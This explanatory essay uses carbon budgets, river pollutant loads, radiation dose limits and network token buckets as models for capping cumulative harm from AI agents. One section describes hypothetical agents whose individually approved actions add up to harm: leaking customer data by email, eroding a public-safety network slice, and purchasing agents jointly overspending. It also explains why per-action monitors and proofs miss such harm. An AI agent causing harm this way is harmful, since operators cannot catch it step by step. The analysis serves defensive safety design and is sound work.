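# Cumulative caps and rate limits in environmental regulation as models for AI constraints

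## Two ways to limit a harm that builds up

Regulators limit harmful releases in two ways. A *rate limit* restricts how much a source may release in each hour, day or year, regardless of what it released earlier. A *cumulative cap* restricts the total released over a long period, or for ever. Which one fits depends on how the harm works. A rate limit suits a town's sewage, because a river may withstand it if it arrives slowly but lose its fish if the same amount arrives in one afternoon. A cumulative cap suits carbon dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere so long that warming depends on the sum of past emissions. Releasing the same amount more slowly mostly delays the warming.

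Carbon budgets, pollutant load limits for rivers and lakes, and radiation dose limits are three long-running attempts to cap a total. Designers of AI safeguards now face a similar problem, because a system that acts on its own can take thousands of small steps that are each harmless enough to permit but whose effects add up.

### Stocks, flows and a bath

The usual teaching example is a bath. In the London School of Economics explainer *What is meant by ‘stock’ and ‘flow’?*, the tub stands for the atmosphere, the water for the greenhouse gas that has built up, and the taps for human emissions. The amount of water in the tub at a given moment is a *stock*, measured in litres. The rate at which water comes out of the taps is a *flow*, measured in litres per minute. Water also leaves through the drain, just as carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere for oceans and plants. If a twentieth of the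 water drains away each minute, the *decay rate*, written δ, is 0.05 per minute.

The water level in a bathtub stops rising only when the tap runs no faster than the drain. This is apparently less obvious than it sounds. In *Risk Communication on Climate*, Sterman asked participants to estimate how much carbon dioxide the oceans and plants would remove from the air, and then to draw the emissions path that would hold the atmospheric amount steady. The task requires no climatology or calculus, yet Sterman traces public confusion about the urgency of emission cuts to a basic misconception of this kind.

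If the plug is in and the tub holds 200 litres, a tap limited to ten litres a minute can fill it in twenty minutes. After that, water runs onto the floor even though nobody has broken the rate limit. A cumulative cap of 200 litres prevents the flood at any tap speed, but it is harder to enforce. A glance at the tap is enough to check a rate limit, whereas a cap requires a *ledger*, a running record of every *charge*, which is the amount debited for one release (here, each jug or minute of running water). If nobody has measured the tub exactly, a careful household might allocate only 180 litres and leave the other 20 as a *margin of safety*.

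Most real limits add up a quantity over some *window* of time. Suppose a household limits itself to 150 litres of water a day. With a fixed window, the count resets at midnight and the household gets its full allowance back, which is called *replenishment*. Someone could then run 150 litres at half past eleven and another 150 just after midnight, putting 300 litres into a 200-litre tub within an hour without breaking the limit. A rolling window, which always covers the last 24 hours, would prohibit the second bath that night but allow it the following night. If the tub hadn't been drained by then, it would still overflow.

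Two more terms describe moving part of an allowance from one window to another. If the household uses only 100 litres on Monday and carries the other 50 into Tuesday, it is *banking*. If it uses 200 on Monday and accepts a limit of 100 on Tuesday, it is *borrowing*. The two-day total stays at 300 litres either way, but the most the household can use in one day rises from 150 litres to 200.

Confusing a flow with a total can lead to targets that fail to limit the total. Suppose two countries each emit 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and promise to reach 50 million by the tenth year. One halves its emissions at once and emits 500 million tonnes over the decade. The other waits until the final year and emits 950 million. Both meet the target. The Canadian Climate Institute's *Taking stock* makes this argument against one-off yearly targets and recommends budgets for consecutive periods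 of, say, five years, within which a government may emit more now if it cuts more later. *The cumulative carbon budget and its implications* (Millar, Allen and colleagues, 2016) found that the overwhelming majority of climate policies instead aimed at the flow of carbon dioxide in 2030 or 2050.

### Three regimes that add up different things

The three environmental regimes all use the language of totals, but they total different things, over different stretches of time, for different parties.

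A *carbon budget* is a lifetime total. *Annex I*, the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines it as the most carbon dioxide that humanity can emit, net of removals, while keeping warming to a given level with a given probability. Governments choose the temperature goal, and scientists estimate the corresponding budget. The budget does not renew on a schedule, and cumulative emissions stop rising only when annual net emissions fall to zero.

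A *total maximum daily load*, or TMDL, is a flow limit; "total" means the sum across sources. Treatment works, farms, storm drains and natural background all count towards it, along with a margin of safety. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes it in *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* as the maximum amount of a pollutant that may enter a body of water if the water is to meet its quality standards and go on meeting them. States calculate the load for waters where, EPA says elsewhere, technology-based rules and other required controls are not stringent enough, and the agency approves the result or writes a replacement. Regulators set the limit on flow so that the amount in the water stays acceptable.

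A *radiation dose limit* caps the total dose one person may receive over a period of years. It is set in millisieverts (mSv) of *effective dose*, which weights exposure by the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches, so that different exposures can be measured on one scale. The limit for workers is an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, or 100 mSv in total, with no single year above 50 mSv, according to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, an online reference from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). It covers all regulated sources together but excludes natural background radiation and a worker's own medical treatment. The aim is to avoid a risk of later illness, chiefly cancer, that would be considered intolerable in planned work. The ICRP cannot legislate, but virtually all national rules build on its advice, according to *The 2007 Recommendations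 of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007).

A worker who receives 50 mSv in one year therefore has 50 mSv left for the other four, after which the allowance resets. A carbon budget does not reset. Each regime sets its amount by working back from a condition worth protecting (a temperature, the quality of a lake, a person's health). Anyone who borrows the word "budget" for an AI system has to say which of these arrangements they mean and what condition the number protects.

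### Permitted steps, unapproved outcomes

An *AI agent* is a program in which an AI model, usually a language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, databases and payment systems. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) points out that one agent may make thousands of tool calls while its human operator reviews a handful of decisions. Automatic checks cover the rest, and most of them assess one action at a time.

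*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives an everyday example of what such checks miss. An agent has to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. It searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves what it needs in a working file and sends the result through an outside email service. A checker that examined each action alone would probably approve all of them. But the message contains raw customer data as well as the summary, so the company has leaked that data. Dhodapkar and Pishori define *safety drift* as a sequence of actions that each pass as safe in their immediate context but together violate a safety property.

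That leak comes from a bad combination more than an excessive amount, since one confidential file and one outgoing email are enough to cause it. The safety state that Dhodapkar and Pishori use fits this pattern because it records the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has touched so far, not a running total. A rule against sending anything outside after reading confidential files would prevent this sort of failure better than a cumulative cap.

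In other cases, actions that are each acceptable add up to a harm. Lotfi and Karim describe an agent that schedules capacity on a 5G phone network and keeps lowering the priority of the portion set aside for public safety. Each reallocation passes its local check, but eventually the network misses the recovery time that the rules require. In their second example, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges, each for a good reason, but together they breach an aggregate observation requirement. Both examples are hypothetical, but neither requires an attacker or a malfunction. Several agents can also produce this effect together. In Mohammadi's *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), fifty purchasing agents each stay within their own spending limits but jointly overspend.

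The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents on long tasks can gradually slide into unsafe conditions, so the damage appears late and is hard to attribute. One response is to stop the agent before the total harm gets too high. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which concerns military AI agents, proposes a numerical limit on the irreversible consequences an agent can accumulate before a human must authorise it again.

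Stricter checks on each action could also limit the total harm, but they would block legitimate actions too. Suppose a company expects an agent to make about ten thousand payments and wants the total to stay below a million euros. A limit on single payments can guarantee this only if it is about 100 euros, which would block a good deal of ordinary business. If the agent makes twenty thousand payments, even that limit no longer guarantees that the total stays below a million.

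### What a proof of safety covers

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees, not only checks and tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components.

The *formal specification* is a mathematically exact statement of what is acceptable, for instance that the car never hits a pedestrian. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the car's actions affect its surroundings, including how quickly it brakes on a wet road and how pedestrians may move. The *verifier* checks the car's control system against the specification, using the world model to predict the effects of the car's actions, and produces a result that others can audit. That result may be a proof that the system always complies, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

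Such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model behind it, and even a small chance of error at each step compounds over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over *n* steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps, about 90% for a hundred and about 37% for a thousand. The true chance of staying safe may be much higher, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

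A bound on each action has a similar weakness. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) explores a safeguard that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm in its context, and rejects the action if the probability is too high. If the threshold is one in a thousand, an agent that takes ten thousand actions just under it could be expected to cause almost ten harmful events, even though the safeguard approved every action. A per-action bound therefore limits the total harm only if somebody also limits the number of actions.

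The main difficulty would remain even without uncertainty. If the specification for the company's payments is "no single payment exceeds 100 euros", the agent could spend two million euros over twenty thousand payments. Even with a perfect world model and a verifier that proves compliance with complete certainty, the proof would still be correct, because the specification doesn't limit the running total.

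Looking further ahead helps only up to the horizon. For example, an operator might obtain a proof that the agent will spend at most 5,000 euros over its next fifty steps, and renew it every fifty steps. If each proof starts counting from zero, all of them can be true while the total grows without limit.

The approach allows a specification to limit totals. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification, so if the specification mentioned accumulated spending, the model would have to track it. But someone has to write that in, and the habit of thinking in rates is strong. Their example of how society might state the level of safety it demands is the number of accidents of a given size per year. A system that met a limit of one serious accident a year could have fifty of them in fifty years.

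## When a rate limit also bounds the total

Serious accidents add up over the years because they don't undo themselves. But wind carries smoke away, so a factory that emits the same amount every day for fifty years doesn't leave fifty years' worth of smoke over the town. For harms that clear in this way, a rate limit also limits the total present at any time, and a little algebra shows when this works.

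### Stocks that drain and stocks that don't

Write S for the stock, e for the inflow per year and δ for the decay rate. The stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = e − δS

which is what comes in minus what drains away. Suppose a source releases 10 units a year and δ is 0.1 per year. When the stock is 40 units, the drain removes 4 units a year, so the stock grows by 6 a year. At 100 units the drain removes 10 a year, exactly as much as comes in, and the growth stops. Above 100 units the stock shrinks.

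The same reasoning works for any rate limit r. Once the stock reaches r/δ, the drain removes as much as the source may release. A stock that starts below r/δ can't rise past it, and one that starts above it falls towards it. If the starting amount is S₀, the stock never exceeds the larger of S₀ and r/δ. So a regulator who wants to keep the stock below some level S_max can limit the inflow to δ·S_max without tracking past releases, provided the stock starts below S_max.

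If δ = 0, nothing leaves the stock. A source that releases r every year has added rT after T years, so only a cumulative cap can keep the stock below S_max permanently.

The table shows the stock that builds up from nothing at a steady 10 units a year, rounded to whole units.

| Years | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 952 | 1,000 |
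| 1,000 | 100 | 6,321 | 10,000 |

With δ = 0.001, the stock has a ceiling of 10,000 units but takes thousands of years to get close. Decay reduces the total by less than 5% over a century, so a planner with a hundred-year horizon can ignore it. (For a stock that starts empty, the total after T years is (r/δ)(1 − exp(−δT)).) Carbon dioxide is close to this case. The first row shows why it is hard to tell from early monitoring whether a harm decays. After two years, a stock that will level off at 100 units is only two units below one that will grow for ever.

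Methane leaves the atmosphere much faster than carbon dioxide. *Demonstrating GWP* (Lynch, Cain and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple climate model to simulate a new source that emits 4 million tonnes of methane a year, roughly the United Kingdom's recent average, for 200 years. The model gives methane an average lifetime of 12 years, so δ is about 1/12 and the formula puts the ceiling at 48 million tonnes. In the simulation, the extra methane rose quickly and levelled off after a few decades. In the same experiment with carbon dioxide, the concentration was still rising at the end.

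The starting stock matters when a regulator acts late. *Simple Mass-specific Rates* gives the example of a lake that holds 300 kg of phosphorus, receives 100 kg a year from a treatment plant and loses phosphorus at a rate of 0.4 per year. The lake is therefore losing 120 kg a year, and its stock is falling towards 250 kg. If the lake can tolerate 260 kg, an input limit of 104 kg a year (0.4 × 260) would keep a stock of 260 kg steady, but a stock that starts at 300 kg would approach 260 kg without reaching it. At the current input of 100 kg a year, the stock would reach 260 kg in about four years. If the plant stopped discharging, that would take about four months.

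This assumes that the regulator knows δ and that it stays constant. If the regulator believes the decay rate is 0.1 but it is actually 0.05, a limit of 10 units a year lets the stock reach 200 units instead of 100. Decay can also weaken as the stock grows. Millar and colleagues describe how oceans and plants take up a smaller share of carbon dioxide emissions as the gas builds up and the climate warms. In that case, the regulator needs to know what fraction of the stock would decay each year at S_max, which may be smaller than the fraction that decays today.

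The stock also grows in proportion to the number of sources. If fifty sources each emit the permitted 10 units a year, the stock with δ = 0.1 levels off at 5,000 units instead of 100, and the stock with no decay reaches 50,000 units after a century instead of 1,000. Even when the harm decays quickly, a per-source limit bounds the stock only if somebody also limits the number of sources.

### Five ways to write a limit

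"Ten units a year" can mean several rules. A source may be allowed to release all ten in one afternoon or may have to spread them out, and it may or may not be able to save some for next year. The table shows the most that a source can release in any interval of length L under each of the five most common forms. The symbol ⌈L/W⌉ means L divided by W, rounded up to a whole number. The last two columns use a ceiling of 1 unit per step, windows of 10 units a year, a token bucket with σ = 10 units and ρ = 10 units a year, and a lifetime cap of 1,000 units.

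| Form | Rule | Most in any interval of length L | In one day | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step ceiling | at most c in each step | c × number of steps | 1 × number of steps | 1 × number of steps |
| Fixed window | at most B between resets, which come every W | B × (⌈L/W⌉ + 1) | 20 | 1,010 |
| Rolling window | at most B in any stretch of length W | B × ⌈L/W⌉ | 10 | 1,000 |
| Token bucket | spend from a store of at most σ that refills at rate ρ | σ + ρL | about 10 | 1,010 |
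| Lifetime cap | at most C, ever | C | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Over a century, the worst-case totals for the two windows and the bucket are within 1% of each other, but they differ much more over a day. Only the lifetime cap has a worst-case total that stops growing as L increases, so it is the only one of the five that bounds a stock that doesn't decay.

The per-step ceiling, like the 100-euro limit on the agent's payments, is the weakest of the five because it contains no clock.

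### What happens at the reset

The household that ran two baths around midnight used a loophole that every fixed window has. A source can release its whole allowance B just before the reset and again just after it, for a total of 2B. That is the most it can release in any interval shorter than a window, because such an interval contains at most one reset. Web services that limit how often a client may contact them have the same loophole, and *Fixed window, sliding window, or token bucket?* (atharva, 2026) warns users of one commercial firewall about it.

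If a stock decays, the loophole raises its peak but does not remove the ceiling. If the earlier source, with δ = 0.1, releases its 10 units all at once every 31 December, after many years the stock peaks at about 105 units rather than 100, because the releases are not spread over the year. If the source then uses the next year's allowance on 1 January, the stock reaches 115. For a regulator who chose 10 units a year to keep the stock below 100, that peak is 15% too high. Monthly windows with a twelfth of the allowance each would cut the worst case to about 101.

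A rolling window removes the loophole but requires more record-keeping. Scrimba's *Sliding window algorithms* describes keeping a timestamp for every accepted request and, when a new one arrives, counting those within one window's length before it. *Rate Limiting Patterns* describes an approximation that needs only two counters, one for the current minute and one for the previous minute. If 30% of the current minute has passed, with 20 requests so far and 70 in the previous minute, the estimate for the last sixty seconds is 20 + 0.7 × 70 = 69.

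This estimate assumes that the 70 earlier requests arrived evenly. If they all came in the second half of that minute, the true count is 90, and a service with a limit of 80 would still accept more requests. The error hardly matters for web traffic, but it might for releases that do lasting damage, particularly if the source can choose its timing.

### The token bucket

A *token bucket* allows bursts but limits their size. Network engineers use it to share capacity on a line. Tokens enter an imaginary bucket at a steady rate ρ, and sending one unit of data uses up one token. The bucket holds at most σ tokens, and any that arrive when it is full are lost.

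The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a bucket that holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds. Starting with a full bucket, a sender can send four packets of data at once, after which the bucket takes 12 milliseconds to refill. If the sender instead sends one packet every millisecond, the first five go through, but the bucket holds only two-thirds of a token when the sixth arrives. The operator can delay that packet, drop it, or let it through marked as over the limit.

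The formula in the table follows from counting tokens. At the start of any interval the bucket holds at most σ tokens, and during an interval of length L at most ρL more are added, so the sender can send at most σ + ρL. Wroclawski (1997), an internet standard for reserving network capacity, uses this bound as the test of compliance over all time periods, so the sender gains nothing from the choice of start date.

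A token bucket is a form of banking with a maximum balance. *Token Bucket* compares two senders that both average one megabyte a second. One sends steadily and needs almost no bucket. The other sends half a megabyte a second for two seconds, which saves one megabyte of tokens, and then sends two megabytes in the third second, so it needs a bucket size (σ) of one megabyte. Even if it had stayed idle for a year, it would have saved only one megabyte. A fixed window has no carry-over, but its reset allows a burst of 2B, whereas a bucket never allows an instantaneous burst above σ.

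A bucket can allow more use in a day than a rolling window with the same daily limit, though. If the household had a 150-litre bucket that refilled at 150 litres a day, it could empty the bucket in the evening and then use the refill as it arrived, for a total of 300 litres in 24 hours. A rolling window would have limited it to 150.

The result for decaying stocks needs only a small change to cover bursts. In the worst case, a source releases at rate ρ until the stock settles at ρ/δ, which leaves the bucket full, and then releases the whole bucket at once. So the stock never exceeds max(S₀, ρ/δ) + σ. To stay below 100 units with δ = 0.1 and σ = 20, the refill rate can be at most 8 units a year, compared with 10 for a source that never releases in bursts.

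When several senders have their own buckets, their rates and bucket sizes add up. N identical senders can together send a burst of N times σ, but only if they all empty their buckets at the same moment. Network operators often count on this not happening. Wroclawski lets them promise more capacity than they have, as long as they are quite sure that actual use will stay below the sum of the promises.

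Assuming that users won't all peak at once is reasonable for phone calls but less so for harms with a common trigger. A heavy storm makes every drain in a valley overflow on the same night, and copies of one AI agent might all react to the same news. Adding a shared limit to the individual ones is safer. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes two senders with bucket sizes of 200 and 300 whose combined traffic has to fit a bucket of 400, so either can use its full burst, but not both at once.

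### When a cap needs a rate limit too

A lifetime cap is a token bucket that starts full and never refills, with σ equal to the whole cap and ρ equal to zero. The formula then gives the same maximum for a minute as for a century, so the cap allows someone to use all of it in the first minute.

Many harms with an acute threshold involve two stocks, one that drains quickly and one that drains slowly, and each needs its own limit. For example, most adults can drink a bottle of whisky over a month without much trouble, but drinking it in an hour can kill. Alcohol in the blood is dangerous above a threshold but clears within about a day, while some of the damage to the liver stays. A limit on the yearly total protects the liver but doesn't prevent someone from drinking a lethal amount in an hour.

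Climate change has a version of the same problem. Bowerman, Frame and colleagues (2011), in *Cumulative carbon emissions, emissions floors and short-term rates of warming*, ran a simple climate model on hundreds of possible emission paths. Cumulative emissions largely determined how warm the planet eventually became, but not how fast it warmed. The fastest rate of warming, which affects how feasible and expensive it is to adapt, rose with the peak rate of emissions. A path can therefore stay within the total and still warm the planet too fast for people to adapt, for example by rebuilding sea walls. Bowerman and colleagues suggest that policy should use both cumulative emissions and the peak rate of emissions.

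Network engineers have long combined limits in this way. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* pairs a small bucket that refills quickly, to control the peak rate, with a larger one that refills slowly, to control the average. In its example, a sender going as fast as the limits allow can send seven packets in the first 5.5 milliseconds, at a pace set by the small bucket. The large bucket is then nearly empty, so the next packet has to wait until the tenth millisecond, and each one after that takes another five milliseconds. Shenker, Partridge and Guerin (1997) express the same idea as a formula in *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service*. In any period T, the traffic may not exceed M + min[pT, ρT + σ − M], where p is the peak rate, ρ is the average rate, σ is the size of the large bucket and M is the size of the largest packet. The peak rate therefore limits traffic over short periods, and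 the average rate takes over as the period gets longer.

The radiation rule for workers, with its five-year total and its lower ceiling for any single year, has the same structure.

A rate limit can be worth adding to a cap even if the harm has no acute threshold, because it gives people time to notice a mistake. With both in place, the total over an interval of length L is at most the smaller of C and σ + ρL, so using up the cap takes at least (C − σ)/ρ. Suppose the company gives its payment agent a lifetime cap of a million euros and a bucket of 20,000 euros that refills at 10,000 euros an hour. If the agent starts paying the wrong supplier, it needs at least 98 hours to spend the million, whereas with the cap alone it could spend it all before anyone had read the first alert.

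### Choosing a limit

A designer should first ask whether the harm decays, which isn't always the same as whether the substance does. Sewage washes out of a river within days, but the loss of the fish it killed lasts longer. In the methane experiment by Lynch and colleagues, the amount of gas levelled off after a few decades, but the temperature kept rising slowly because the climate takes much longer to adjust. If a harm doesn't decay, or nobody can show that it does, the cautious choice is to treat δ as zero and cap the total.

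If the stock does decay, the choice between a rate limit and a cap depends on δT, the decay rate multiplied by the activity's planned duration. When δT is 5 or more, the stock gets within 1% of its ceiling during the planned period, and a rate limit of δ·S_max, less an allowance for bursts, is enough. When δT is 0.1 or less, decay removes under 5% of the total, and a cap is the better choice. For values in between, the formula (r/δ)(1 − exp(−δT)) gives the expected stock from a steady inflow r.

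A rate limit also bounds a stock that doesn't decay if the activity stops on a fixed date. Ten years at no more than 10 units a year adds at most 100 units. But projects that work tend to get extended, and the bound no longer holds if someone extends the project or starts a second one alongside it.

If a sudden release would do damage that the same amount spread over a year would not, there is an acute threshold, and the designer also needs a burst limit over a window short enough to match the danger. For example, a daily limit does not protect a river's fish if releasing the whole day's allowance in one afternoon would kill them. For the payment agent, money sent to the wrong account may never be recovered, so δ is close to zero and the company needs a cap on the running total. It would also need an hourly limit if a few hours of mistaken payments could leave it unable to pay its staff.

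## Carbon budgets: from a temperature limit to a total

Oceans and plants take up roughly half of the carbon dioxide people emit each year, but the warming from the gas barely declines for centuries after emissions stop. The limit therefore has to be a cumulative cap. To set it, climate scientists work out how many more tonnes would warm the world to the temperature limit governments have chosen.

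### Why warming follows the total

Long-term warming from carbon dioxide is close to proportional to the total amount ever emitted, as Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, a yearly update of the IPCC's main climate figures. Their central estimate is 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes (1,000 gigatonnes, or Gt) emitted.

The near-proportional link between total emissions and warming is partly a coincidence, because the steps between them are not linear. Each extra unit of carbon dioxide in the air traps less heat than the one before, since the gas already absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best. The concentration has risen from around 278 parts per million in 1750 to about 428 in 2026, according to *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, a yearly count of emissions and where the carbon goes. Ten more parts per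 million now trap about a third less heat than they would have in 1750. But as uptake by oceans and plants weakens, more of each new tonne stays in the air, which roughly cancels this effect.

A similar cancellation explains why the timing of emissions has little effect on the eventual temperature. After emissions stop, the oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet. But they also absorb less heat as they warm, which leaves more at the surface. The temperature therefore stays close to where it was when emissions stopped.

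Methane clears from the air too quickly to follow this pattern, so a carbon dioxide budget has to account separately for methane and other pollutants.

### From degrees to tonnes

The calculation has five inputs. The table gives the central values that Forster and colleagues use for a limit of 1.5 °C above the 1850–1900 average.

| Input | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Warming so far | human-caused warming, averaged over 2016–2025 | 1.24 °C |
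| Warming per tonne | the ratio of warming to cumulative carbon dioxide | 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt |
| Delayed warming | any further warming after carbon dioxide emissions stop | none |
| Other pollutants | future warming from everything except carbon dioxide | 0.10 °C |
| Earth-system feedbacks | effects such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost | 7 Gt |

The first step is to find how much of the 1.5 °C is still available for carbon dioxide:

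1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C

Dividing by the warming per tonne turns degrees into gigatonnes:

0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 356 Gt

Forster and colleagues round this to about 360 Gt. Much of it has already gone, however. The figure of 1.24 °C is a ten-year average, so it describes the middle of the decade, around the end of 2020. Between then and the end of 2025, people emitted another 213 Gt. Subtracting that and the 7 Gt for feedbacks gives the amount left at the start of 2026:

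356 − 213 − 7 ≈ 136 Gt

The published figure is 130 Gt. Rounding in the inputs can account for the difference, because each hundredth of a degree corresponds to about 22 Gt, or six months of world emissions. The result is therefore also sensitive to which measure of warming is used. Forster and colleagues use human-caused warming instead of the measured temperature, since a year that is hot because of natural variation doesn't use up any of the budget. Using the measured average for the same decade, 1.26 °C, would lower the result by about 44 Gt, a third of the remaining budget.

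At the 2025 rate of about 42 Gt a year, 130 Gt lasts a little over three years, until early 2029. Forster and colleagues separately estimate from the warming trend that human-caused warming will reach 1.5 °C around 2030, because it stood at 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C a decade. They don't expect the two dates to match exactly, because past emissions may still cause some delayed warming or a little cooling, and other pollutants will go on warming and cooling the planet.

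### Choosing a probability

A budget of 130 Gt gives only even odds of staying below 1.5 °C. Budgets are quoted with odds mainly because nobody knows exactly how much warming each tonne causes. A government that wants better odds has to plan as if each tonne causes more warming. The published budget for an 83% chance implies about 0.64 °C per 1,000 Gt, instead of 0.45 °C.

The next table shows part of the range that Forster and colleagues publish, in gigatonnes from the start of 2026.

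| Limit | 17% chance | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 340 | 130 | 80 | 30 |
| 1.7 °C | 930 | 500 | 390 | 300 |
| 2.0 °C | 1,800 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 |

The choice of column sets the margin of safety. A planner who moves from 50% to 67% sets aside 50 Gt for a limit of 1.5 °C, which is more than a third of the remaining budget, and 190 Gt for a limit of 2 °C, which is less than a fifth. A margin takes a larger share of the remaining budget late in the life of a cap, because the uncertainty covers emissions since the end of 2020 as well as future ones, but the margin can come only out of what is left.

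The percentages are also less certain than they sound, because they cover only uncertainty about the warming per tonne. Forster and colleagues put the likely range for warming so far at 1.0 to 1.5 °C. If the true figure were 1.34 °C instead of 1.24 °C, the same calculation would give a budget of about minus 90 Gt. When they also allow for delayed warming, other pollutants and poorly understood feedbacks, some of the budgets for high odds of staying within low temperature limits turn negative.

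### How the cap moves

In its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC put the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C at 500 Gt of CO2 from the start of 2020. By the start of 2026, the estimate had fallen by 370 Gt, to 130 Gt. Emissions accounted for about 250 Gt of the drop, and re-estimation of the budget accounted for the other 120 Gt or so.

Most of the re-estimated part, around 100 Gt, concerns *aerosols*, fine particles and droplets that mostly reflect sunlight. Burning coal and heavy fuel oil releases sulphur dioxide, which forms such droplets, so the same chimneys that warm the planet also cool it a little. In 2016–2025, greenhouse gases alone would have warmed the world by about 1.52 °C, while other human influences took off 0.28 °C. As countries clean up their air, that cooling fades and exposes warming that it had masked. Newer models give the effect more weight, which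 leaves less room for carbon dioxide. A newer set of emission scenarios removed another 10 Gt or so, and recent high temperatures accounted for a few tens of gigatonnes. (These are rounded figures and add up to slightly more than the total.)

Revisions can also increase the estimate. It was also 130 Gt a year earlier, although the world emitted about 42 Gt in between. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) attributes this to a smaller rise than expected in the estimate of human-caused warming, which largely offset the year's emissions. According to Forster and colleagues, the rise was smaller partly because a new version of one temperature dataset slightly lowered the figures for past warming.

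Different teams also get different totals. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists that tracks emissions, put the remaining budget at 150 Gt, or less than four years of emissions, in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. This figure covers emissions from 2027 onwards, as the Japanese newspaper *Shimbun Akahata* (しんぶん赤旗, 2026) reported, while the 130 Gt that Forster and colleagues found also covers 2026. The project expects emissions of 43.3 Gt in 2026, and subtracting those from the 130 Gt leaves about 87 Gt. From the same starting date, the two estimates therefore differ by about 63 Gt.

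The higher figure probably comes from averaging an older and a newer estimate, as the project did in 2025. The IPCC's 500 Gt, less about 250 Gt for 2020–2025 and 43 Gt for 2026, comes to 207 Gt. The average of 207 and 87 is 147, which rounds to 150. If so, half the weight in the higher figure comes from an estimate that predates the aerosol revision.

Even estimates of past emissions change. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) notes that the Global Carbon Project raised its figures for past fossil emissions by around 0.3 Gt a year, largely because cement seems to reabsorb less carbon dioxide than scientists had thought. Over six years this adds about 2 Gt, which is small compared with the other revisions.

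Decisions that governments have yet to take may change the budget most. Forster and colleagues assume that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four-fifths. Depending on how those cuts go, the budget could be about 200 Gt higher or lower. At the low end, the 130 Gt would become minus 70 Gt, meaning the world had already exceeded its budget. The cap on carbon dioxide therefore depends on how well people limit the flow of methane, which comes largely from cattle, rice fields and leaking gas pipes. This is also true for higher temperature limits. Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026) describes research which found that keeping peak warming well below 2 °C requires stringent methane cuts as well as net-zero targets for carbon dioxide.

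### Is the number too malleable to govern by?

A government that wanted to emit more could justify a larger budget without falsifying anything. It could accept a 33% chance of staying within 1.5 °C instead of 67%, which raises the budget from 80 to 210 Gt. It could also assume that other countries will succeed in cutting methane, average in an older estimate, or move the limit to 1.7 °C. For 1.5 °C alone, the published budgets range from 10 Gt at a 90% chance to 480 Gt at a 10% chance, or from three months to more than eleven years of current emissions. It is hard to see how such an adjustable number could constrain a government, whereas a statistician can check a target for next year's emissions when the year is over.

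People disagree about the size of the total but not about whether there is one. Unlike a yearly target, any finite cap on the total requires net emissions to reach zero eventually. If the world cut its emissions by 90% and then stopped cutting, it would still use up a budget of 130 Gt in about 31 years and one of 480 Gt in about 114.

The cap also gives a rough date for net zero. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, a budget lasts twice as long as it would at the current rate. Starting from 42 Gt a year in 2026, a budget of 130 Gt would require net zero in about six years, and a budget of 480 Gt in about 23. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* likewise reports that, to stop warming at around 1.5 °C, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 6 Gt every year.

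The reply seems right about where emissions have to end up, which most flow targets don't establish, but it is weaker on how fast they have to get there. An energy minister who expects net zero in 2032 would close gas plants that a minister who expects it in 2049 would keep running for most of their working lives. The budget can't determine which date to plan for until someone sets the temperature limit, the odds of staying within it and the treatment of other pollutants, and those decisions are partly political.

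Governments have good reason to choose a low carbon budget. If a later revision raises it, they can slow their cuts, but if a revision lowers it after they have emitted the difference, they have to take carbon dioxide back out of the air, which is much harder than not emitting it. It would also help to agree in advance who recalculates the budget, how often and from which data, so that nobody can pick the most convenient estimate each year. Some countries divide the long-term total into five-year budgets fixed by law, which at least gives each government a number to meet.

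### Overshoot and later removal

Emissions can continue after the budget runs out, so the estimate of what remains can fall below zero. Forster and colleagues define a negative remaining budget as a commitment to exceed the temperature limit even if carbon dioxide emissions stopped at once. Returning below the limit would require *net negative emissions*, which means removing more carbon dioxide from the air than people emit. The period above the limit is called an *overshoot*. It lets people emit now and remove the excess later, with no fixed date for doing so.

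Reversing an overshoot would require removing very large amounts of carbon dioxide. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt, returning from 1.7 °C to 1.5 °C through carbon dioxide removal alone would take about 440 Gt of net removal, and returning from 1.8 °C would take about 670 Gt. These amounts equal between ten and sixteen years of today's emissions, and the net removal would begin only after emissions had reached net zero. Deep cuts in methane could provide part of the cooling, because methane's warming fades when emissions fall.

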